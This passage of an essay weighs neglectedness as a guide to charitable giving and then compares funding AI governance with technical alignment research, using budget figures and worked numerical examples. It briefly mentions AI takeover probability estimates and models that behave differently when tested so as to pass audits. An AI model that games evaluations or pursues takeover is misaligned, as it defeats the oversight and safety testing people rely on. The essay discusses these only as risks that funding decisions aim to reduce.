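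A donor who thinks the disaster is ten times as likely as other people do gets the same number, but has less reason to trust it. The donor could be wrong about the likelihood, and better-informed funders may be right, whereas caring more about future people isn't a factual mistake. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, treats both K and the amount of money in a field as proxies for something close to an expected value, which is what a donor wants to know.

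### Asking why a problem is neglected

A donor who can't estimate K can still ask why others have stayed away, and count neglect in a cause's favour only when the reason has nothing to do with the cause's merit. For example, people commonly overlook harm to foreigners, animals and future generations, and risks that are unlikely or hard to picture, but this doesn't imply that work on these problems would fail.

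Most funding gaps will have several explanations. Suppose one field gets $10m and a similar-looking one gets $100m, and a donor concludes that indifference to future people accounts for a fourfold difference, leaving a 2.5-fold difference unexplained. The fourfold difference counts in full. If merit accounts for half the variation in the unexplained part, that part counts only as its square root, about 1.6. The next dollar should then do about 6.3 times as much good in the smaller field, compared with 10 times under the neglectedness rule and 3.2 times if the donor knew nothing about the reasons for the gap.

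Anyone who likes a cause can think of a prejudice that explains why others ignore it. One way to test such an explanation is to see whether the same prejudice has held back similar causes. Lead poisoning, for example, gets far less philanthropic money than malaria relative to the harm it does. Both mostly harm people in poor countries, so indifference to foreigners can't explain the difference. Lead may get less because its damage is slow and hard to see. If so, work on other slow poisons should be underfunded too.

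Some problems have no obvious reason to be neglected. For example, governments and companies would gain from better forecasting, and academics would win prestige for a theory that prevented wars. If such a problem attracts little effort, it may be very hard to solve. It could still be worth working on if success would be valuable enough, but its neglect would not be a reason to do so.

The reason a problem is neglected also affects what kind of work to do. When people ignore a risk because it is unfamiliar, early publicity may bring in far more money than a donor could give, as governments and companies begin to act in their own interest. Indifference to animals is likely to last longer because the people who could help gain nothing from changing their minds. Direct work on animal welfare may therefore stay short of money for decades.

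### Dividing by the full cost

None of this helps much with a project that achieves nothing until it is large. For such projects, the researcher Fin Moorhouse suggested asking what share of a problem the project could solve in a reasonable best case, how much money a serious attempt would take, and how likely that attempt would be to succeed. The donor then calculates

average value = scale × share solved × chance of success / full cost

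where scale is the value of solving the whole problem. The donor pays the full cost of the project with the highest average that fits the budget, then repeats the process with whatever money is left.

Suppose a donor has $20m and two options. The first is to build five rural clinics at $1m each. The neediest district gets the first clinic, so the five do 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units of good in turn. The second is to fund a vaccine against another disease, which would cost $20m to develop and has a 25% chance of working. Spending less than $20m would produce no vaccine.

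| | Clinics | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Value of solving the whole problem | 160 | 800 |
| Share solved in the best case | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of success | 100% | 25% |
| Full cost | $5m | $20m |
| Average value per $1m | 3.2 | 5 |
| Value of the first $1m | 6 | 0 |

A donor who always spends the next dollar where it does the most good starts with the clinics. After funding five, the donor has done 16 units of good and has $15m left, which is too little for the vaccine. Under the full-cost rule, the donor would instead fund the vaccine, which has an expected value of 100 units.

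The answer depends on guesses that are hard to check. The clinics have the higher average if the vaccine's chance of success is below 16%, or if its cost is above about $31m. Enthusiasts for a project tend to overestimate its chance of success and underestimate its cost.

The ranking also depends on how the donor defines a serious attempt. If it means one clinic instead of five, the clinics score 6 and come first, but the $1m spent on them leaves too little for the vaccine. Moorhouse meant the rule for donors whose budgets are well above the cost of a typical project, so that one small grant doesn't rule out a large one. A donor with less money should list the possible ways of spending the whole budget and compare their totals.

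A donor who can stop early may also spend less than the full cost on average. Suppose a $4m trial has a 50% chance of showing that the vaccine can't work. The donor would then spend $4m in half of cases and $20m in the other half, or $12m on average. The overall chance of success is still 25%, so the average value rises from 5 to 8.3 units per $1m. The full $20m must still be available in case the trial goes well.

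### Pledges, pooled funds and lotteries

Ten donors with $2m each can afford the vaccine only if they act together, which a conditional pledge of the kind described earlier lets them do. Each pays $2m into an account that a third party holds, and gets it back to spend on clinics if the total hasn't reached $20m by a deadline. The target could still be wrong. If the vaccine actually costs $30m, all ten are committed to an attempt that is $10m short. Their money also sits idle until the deadline.

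The donors have to agree on a project before they can pledge to it. If they agree only on a goal, they can put their money in a pooled fund and let specialists choose the projects. Coefficient Giving has moved in this direction, launching two new funds in 2025 and changing its name partly because it was working with more donors. Donors to a pooled fund need little information about individual projects, but they must judge whether the managers share their aims and choose well. That can be hard before the fund has a track record.

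Donor lotteries suit people who don't agree on a goal, or who don't have time to research one. Each person pays into a pot, and a random draw decides who directs all of it. Each person's chance of winning is proportional to what they paid. Suppose 100 people each put in $5,000. A typical donation does 1 unit of good per $1,000, and 100 hours of research would improve that by half. For one person giving $5,000, the research would add only 2.5 units, which is hardly worth 100 hours. The lottery winner directs $500,000, so the same research adds 250 units. Before the draw, each person can expect to do 7.5 units of good instead of 5, for an average of one hour's work.

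The other entrants don't need to have good judgement. Someone who puts in 1% of the pot has a 1% chance of directing it, so on average each person directs as much money as they put in. The risk is that the winner won't do the research.

A lottery can also help a donor fund a project they couldn't otherwise afford. A donor with $10m who wants to fund the vaccine could enter a fair lottery with an even chance of winning $20m. This would do 50 units of good on average, far more than the clinics would do. The same gamble is a bad idea where returns diminish. A donor with $1m gets 6 units from the first clinic, but an even chance of winning $2m, enough for clinics worth 10 units, gets only 5 on average.

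### Using the crude rule to decide where to look

Defenders of neglectedness reply that all these methods take too long to apply to every problem. Even Trevor Levin, who called the concept a disaster, said in a post on the EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* page that it may be useful for scanning thousands of possible causes.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible causes, 50 of them outstanding. Reviewing a cause takes 20 hours, and looking up its budget takes one hour. An analyst with 5,000 hours could review 250 causes at random and would find 12 or 13 of the outstanding ones. Or the analyst could look up all 1,000 budgets and review the 200 causes with the smallest. If 10% of those are outstanding, twice the overall rate, the analyst would find 20. The budget check is worthwhile as long as more than 6.25% of the 200 are outstanding, so neglectedness only needs to be slightly informative.

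*Against neglectedness* objects that even a shallow look at a cause gives much better evidence than the heuristic does. That is a good reason to drop the heuristic once a cause has been reviewed, but the review takes twenty times as long as checking the budget. The more serious problem is that the analyst in this example never sees the other 30 outstanding causes, because the filter removes them. Reviewing a random sample of the 800 larger causes would show how much the filter misses. The review also needs to check for trained staff, since causes too small to have any would pass the filter easily.

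A student choosing what to specialise in can't review the grants and jobs that will exist in ten years, and Christiano gives this as one reason to rely on general indicators. But today's figures for a field's size could be badly out of date by then, especially if its budget is doubling every year.

The rule also looks better when compared with the way many donors choose causes. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) describes philanthropists who support education because of an inspiring teacher, or cancer research because of a relative's illness. Looking up budgets could at least lead them to consider causes they wouldn't have come across in their own lives. In *A framework for comparing global problems*, 80,000 Hours is similarly modest about the three-factor method, describing it as just one of the tools the organization uses.

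## Comparing AI governance with technical alignment

Looking up the budgets of AI governance and technical alignment takes far more than an hour, because the main funders rarely report the two separately.

### How the money divides

Coefficient Giving committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1bn in 2026. It published no comparable total for AI policy. Some commitments cover more than one year, such as more than $70m for Redwood Research over two years, so recipients will spend less in 2026 than Coefficient Giving commits that year.

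Alignment research gets only part of this money. Coefficient's technical safety team granted a little over $140m in 2025, about 40% of the $351m if both figures count grants the same way. The rest would then be for security and field-building, which can serve both alignment and governance. Kairos, for example, supports university groups and new organisations. It has raised $50m from Coefficient for two years, and some of the people it recruits may end up in policy.

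Subtracting the $351m from Coefficient's total giving doesn't give a usable estimate of governance funding. Manifund puts the 2025 total at $409m, which would leave $58m. But Manifund calculated that total from the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, worth $324m and $85m, and those lists can omit large grants. The $351m is already more than the $324m listed for the first fund, which also pays for governance.

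Counting grants is also unreliable. The EA Forum essay *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* found only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient listed for 2025. A commenter named five more, each over $1m, including grants to GovAI and the Center for a New American Security. The essay's author admitted that searching the list for the word "policy" had been a weak method.

These are the most useful figures for particular funders and programmes:

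| Money | Amount | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | over $1bn expected in 2026 | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| Alignment Project | over £27m in total | Technical research, paid for by governments, companies and charities |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m in 2025 | Mostly academic research on AI safety |
| Macroscopic | up to $100m in 2026 | All its causes, including animal welfare; governance is its only named AI programme |
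| Astralis Foundation | about $100m in 2026 | Safety and governance capacity in Europe, safety capacity and international cooperation in Asia |
| Public First | over $63m in 2026 | Election spending for candidates who favour AI rules |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $310,000 in 2025 | Lobbying only |

At these figures, Macroscopic, Astralis and Public First total about $263m for 2026. If all of that counts as governance spending, Coefficient's $1bn is almost four times as much. But if only 40% of the $1bn goes to alignment research, as in 2025, the ratio of alignment to governance spending falls to about 1.5. Including Coefficient's policy grants in governance would lower both ratios, and including what AI companies spend on aligning their models would raise them.

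Lobbying is a much smaller category. The EA Forum essay compares the Action Fund's $310,000 with the $105m that 11 large technology companies spent on federal lobbying in 2025, about 340 times as much. But the larger figure combines 11 companies and isn't limited to AI. OpenAI alone spent $2.99m, just under ten times as much as the Action Fund. Political money on the safety side is also hard to trace. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that Public First Action passed at least $5.5m to super PACs without revealing the donors.

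Michael Dickens reviewed the field for the research group Rethink Priorities in 2025. The summary of his review cites quick estimates that work on putting safety ideas into practice gets less than 10% as much money as research. Dickens wrote that he had not seriously tried to estimate the split, but felt sure that research received much more.

### The case for governance

The EA Forum essay argues that research groups already attract tens of millions of dollars each, while many large funders can't or won't pay for lobbying, so individual donors without those limits should give to advocacy. This is the neglectedness rule with a good explanation of why other funders have stayed away. The explanation is stronger for lobbying than for elections, where Public First's spending shows that large sums can now be used.

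A stronger argument starts from how little companies and governments do with what they already know. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, written in mid-2026 by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, cites scores from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%. Closing that 24-point gap would require no new research, though the scores measure practices rather than risk.

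The essay also uses estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as it is, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to implement safety measures. Under a strong international agreement that slows development, he first put it at 7% and has since raised that to about 19%. By his current estimates, securing the agreement would cut the risk by about 26 percentage points. A campaign that made the agreement 0.1 percentage points more likely would cut the risk by 0.026 points, and nobody has good evidence of what such a campaign would cost. Part of the benefit would also come from giving technical researchers more time, so it can't all be credited to governance.

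Industry had 84 of the 97 meetings that senior European Commission staff held on AI in 2023, and civil society had 12. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that industry supplied 37% of the witnesses at hearings on AI in 2025, more than any other group. Only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI contained the word "takeover", though about 7% raised some concern about losing control of AI.

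The head of CeSIA also wants funders to stop treating repetition as waste. A second paper with the same result usually adds little, but an official may need to hear a warning from several independent people before taking it seriously. According to the essay, institutions described as "already covered" have often turned out to have had one talk from one person in 2023. If repetition matters this much, the third briefing may achieve more than the first, and neglectedness would be a poor guide to which officials to approach, even though it is part of the essay's case for approaching more of them.

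The evidence that briefings change policy is weak. The essay cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations, and infers that a single meeting with a busy official does almost nothing. Repeated meetings would therefore be necessary, but the study doesn't show that they work. A better sign is that one campaigner at the advocacy group ControlAI organised a cross-party group of Canadian MPs and prompted parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. The essay's author, who declares an interest in the subject, also accepts that one AI model with alarming hacking abilities may have done more to raise political awareness of cyber risk than all advocacy groups combined.

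Dickens favours advocacy partly because he thinks it is more likely to succeed than technical alignment research, though he considers both unlikely to prevent a catastrophe. He says researchers know they are nowhere near solving alignment, whereas it is less clear how far away good regulation is. That uncertainty is a weak reason for optimism. His better reason is that California's SB 1047 would have become law if it had not been vetoed.

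### The case for technical work

Fox (2025) argued in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* that politicians had little to gain from safety laws at the time, because the public wasn't paying attention and governments were afraid of falling behind in a race. Fox, who works on AI policy at the KIRA Center in Berlin, proposed that governments pay for alignment research instead. He thought politicians of any party could support research to prevent cyberattacks or engineered pandemics, and that it would cost little by government standards.

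Fox estimated that global spending on alignment, including by companies, was less than $400m a year. Eleven countries with existing or planned AI safety institutes had a combined GDP of about $60tn. If they spend around 3% of GDP on research and governments pay for a fifth of it, 1% of that government spending would be $3.6bn a year, nine times Fox's estimate. He thought the money would be useful even if alignment proved unsolvable, because policymakers would learn that a serious attempt had failed.

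Fox's plan needs governance work to get started, since somebody has to persuade the governments to pay. If a $2m campaign raised the chance of a single $3.6bn payment by one percentage point, it would bring in an expected $36m for alignment research. A donor who thinks alignment research is the best use of money might therefore do more for it by funding the campaign than by funding the research directly.

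Politics has also changed since Fox wrote. He expected a "wake-up moment" within one to three years, and by the November 2026 elections most voters were pessimistic about AI and some states had begun to regulate it. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* describes how to make progress even where politicians remain uninterested, by designing proposals that reduce AI risks while genuinely serving goals governments already have. Fox's fund is one such proposal.

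Another argument for technical work, which applies whatever the politics, is that a law can only require what somebody knows how to do. Early AI laws used computing-power thresholds because better tests were not available. According to the CeSIA essay, the policy analyst Dean Ball worries that acting too early will lock in bad rules, and concludes that regulation should be light. Someone who shares his worry also has a reason to fund better tests before regulating.

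The essay replies that the disagreement depends on how likely a catastrophe is. It argues that if the chance of a takeover is about even, doing nothing is far more dangerous than adopting a flawed rule. This argument is persuasive only if the flawed rule would make a takeover less likely. A test that dangerous models pass could make things worse by falsely reassuring people.

### How each field limits the other

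If a law requires an outside audit before a company releases a new model, somebody has to decide which abilities are dangerous and find a test that detects them. The auditors need access to the model and enough skill to notice if it behaves differently when tested. The regulator has to know which results should stop a release. If the tests are unreliable, a company can obey the law and still release a dangerous model.

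Safety methods depend on policy too. A method that slows training or makes a product refuse more requests puts the company that uses it at a disadvantage. A law can remove the disadvantage by holding every competitor to the same requirement. Liability or pressure from customers might do the same, but in each case, as Dickens argues, research reduces risk only when companies or governments act on it.

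A simple formula captures both kinds of dependence:

share of the danger removed = q × a

Here q is the share of dangerous failures that the best available methods would prevent, and a is the share of advanced models on which companies use those methods. If q is 0.3 and a is 0.4, the methods remove 12% of the danger. Raising q by 0.1 removes another 4 percentage points, while raising a by 0.1 removes another 3. The value of raising either share therefore depends on the size of the other.

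Suppose $10m would raise q by 0.01 if spent on better methods, or a by 0.02 if spent on adoption. The first would remove 0.4 percentage points of the danger and the second 0.6. If a new law then raises a to 0.8, technical work becomes the better choice, because the next $10m would remove 0.8 points if spent on better methods and still only 0.6 if spent on adoption.

Comparing the two fields still makes sense despite this dependence, though some people disagree. Nobody can say which field matters more overall, because the product is zero if either factor is. But at any given time the next dollar is better spent on one field than the other, and a donor can try to find out which by checking again after each major law or discovery.

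People in both fields already act as if the fields depend on each other. The head of CeSIA shows policymakers a technical paper on misaligned models in every presentation, despite once thinking that researchers had produced enough such demonstrations. An essay describing this change of mind also asks engineers to build a shared library of safety techniques that companies could adopt cheaply. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance covers law and international coordination as well as "technical AI governance", which could include ways to verify that a company has kept an agreement.

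The formula leaves out some cases. Companies adopt some alignment methods even when no law requires them to, because the methods improve their products, as happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A law against training models above some size could reduce the danger without any test of whether a model is safe, though inspectors would need a way to detect secret training.

### One comparison, step by step

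This example uses made-up inputs to show how the considerations combine. Suppose technical alignment receives $800m a year and governance $200m, and that the two are equally important and equally solvable. Under 1/R, the next dollar is then four times as valuable in governance.

The other assumptions are as follows:

- **Shape of returns:** both fields are on the same square-root curve instead of a logarithmic one, so the fourfold advantage falls to twofold.
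- **Others' response:** each technical dollar leads companies to cut 20 cents of equally good safety work and spend it on something that does no good. Each governance dollar attracts 20 cents that would otherwise have done no good.
- **Scarce inputs:** technical groups can turn 80% of new money into useful work, partly by buying computing power. Policy groups can use only 40%, because they can't find enough advisers whom officials trust.
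- **Threshold:** there is a 50% chance that policy campaigns will get close enough to their goals for extra effort to count.
- **Risk of harm:** technical work has a 10% chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise have done good, and governance work has a 20% chance. The net values are 0.8 and 0.6 of what they would be with no such risk.

| Consideration | Technical | Governance | Value of a governance dollar, relative to a technical one |
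|---|---|---|---|
| 1/R | 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Square-root returns instead | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Others' response | × 0.8 | × 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Scarce inputs | × 0.8 | × 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Threshold | × 1 | × 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Risk of harm | × 0.8 | × 0.6 | 0.56 |

The ranking reverses at the threshold adjustment, and after all the adjustments a dollar spent on technical alignment does about 1.8 times as much good as one spent on governance, which is a governance-to-technical ratio of 0.56. The order of the adjustments determines where the reversal happens but doesn't affect the final ratio. Leaving out any one of square-root returns, scarce inputs or the threshold would raise the ratio to 1.13, which puts governance ahead. Leaving out the risk of harm would raise it only to 0.75.

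An analyst could easily count the same problem twice here. If policy campaigns fall short of the threshold because they lack trusted advisers, both halvings come from the same shortage, and the table should include only one. Governance would then be slightly better than technical alignment. Careful analysts who agree on every fact could therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending on how they treat this overlap.

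The threshold is also the least certain input. If a lobbyist knew that a bill was one vote short and that one senator was undecided, extra effort could be worth twice as much as usual instead of half, and the final figure would be 2.25 in favor of governance.

If only the budgets change, governance comes out ahead only when technical alignment has more than about 12.6 times as much money. Published figures suggest a ratio of 1.5 to 4 for the fields as a whole, although the ratio of all technical work to lobbying alone could well exceed 12.6.

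### An additional person

The same exercise can give a different result for a person, who brings some of the things that money can't quickly buy. Suppose 1,000 people work on technical alignment and 500 on governance. (The CeSIA essay cites an estimate of about 500 for governance, but the 1,000 is made up.) An experienced policy adviser who could do either job equally well is joining one of the two fields.

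The factor for others' response now depends on who would otherwise have taken the job. Suppose the next-best candidate is 60% as good as the newcomer in technical work and 40% as good in governance. The newcomer then adds 0.4 of a full worker in technical work or 0.6 in governance, ignoring what the other candidate does instead. Governance also gets a factor of 2 for scarce inputs, because an adviser whom officials already trust can put unspent money to use.

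| Consideration | Technical | Governance | Value of a person in governance, relative to technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more among 1,000 or 500 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Square-root returns instead | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Others' response | × 0.4 | × 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Scarce inputs | × 1 | × 2 | 4.2 |
| Threshold | × 1 | × 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Risk of harm | × 0.8 | × 0.6 | 1.6 |

This person should go into governance, even though the next dollar should go to technical work. The shortage of trusted advisers makes extra money less valuable in governance and an extra adviser more valuable. A senior alignment researcher who could supervise others would also relieve a shortage, and giving technical work the same factor of 2 for this lowers the final figure to 0.8, which again favors technical work. Personal ability matters just as much, since someone more than 1.6 times as good at research as at policy should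 choose research despite the table's result.

A shortage of skilled people doesn't guarantee them jobs. A commenter on the EA Forum essay, who had five or six years of lobbying experience in the UK, had seen only one or two suitable roles in six to twelve months of looking. BlueDot Impact sees "enormous space" for more advocates, but that doesn't mean there is money to employ them. If experienced lobbyists can't find posts, the field is short of money as well as people, and a donor could do a lot of good by paying one of them to start work.

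A career also lasts longer than a grant, so a student has to guess what the 2030s will need, while a donor can choose again next year. The head of CeSIA expects AI systems to take over much of the research but not the work of getting people to agree. If that guess is right, policy skills would be the safer investment.

### Inside each field

A donor never funds a whole field, and averages can hide the best grant. Suppose the two budgets from the first example divide like this, with the average technical dollar worth 1 unit:

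| Part | Budget | Value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $500m | 0.7 |
| Evaluations | $300m | 1.5 |
| Policy research | $160m | 0.2 |
| Lobbying | $40m | 2.0 |

If donors spread new money in proportion to existing budgets, each dollar is worth 1 unit in technical work and 0.56 in governance, as in the first comparison. Yet governance contains both the best of the four options, lobbying, and the worst, policy research. A donor who picks the better field and then the better part of it funds evaluations and gets 1.5 units per dollar, when lobbying would have given 2.

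The marginal value of work could vary widely within governance. According to the CeSIA essay, the United States has about 3.6 governance researchers for every advocate. If these researchers already produce more proposals than advocates can present, another advocate adds much more than another proposal. The essay suggests a ratio of 1:1, or even three advocates per researcher. Reaching 1:1 without hiring would mean moving more than a third of the researchers into advocacy, and many of them would probably be bad at it.

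Policy research could also be a better choice than lobbying, for example when legislators are ready to act but nobody has drafted a workable bill. If the next policy research dollar were worth 0.6 and the next lobbying dollar 0.4, the average for governance would still be 0.56.

Some parts of the two fields can also depend on each other more than the fields do as a whole. Evaluations and lobbying for a testing law are closely linked, because the law would create demand for the tests and the tests would make the law enforceable. Interpretability and election spending are much less connected. A donor who can afford two grants might do best with a closely linked pair, even if a third option is more valuable alone.

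### What would change each side's mind

Supporters of governance believe that officials fail to act mainly because too few people have explained the risks to them. To test this, advocacy groups could pick 200 legislative staff and brief a random half of them four times over a year, with a different group giving each briefing. Researchers could then compare the questions and amendments from each half's offices. If they found no difference, more briefings of that kind would be a poor use of money. Supporters should also reconsider if regulators gain the power to demand safety tests but can't find any that independent experts trust.

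Supporters of technical work assume that companies will use better methods once they exist. To test this, researchers could choose 20 published methods that outside experts consider useful and affordable, and check how many the leading companies use two years later. If most go unused, new methods will achieve little until companies have a stronger reason to adopt them. Fox recommended alignment funding for a period when the public was paying little attention, so his argument would no longer apply if that changed. If Congress passed a strict testing law in 2027, the premise that policy is blocked would be false.

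If each field limits the other, the better choice between them should change as they grow. To test this, a panel could rate the best unfunded proposals in both fields every year on the same scale. If governance proposals kept scoring higher by the same margin after a major testing law passed, or technical proposals did after a large improvement in tests, the two fields would depend on each other much less than the formula implies.
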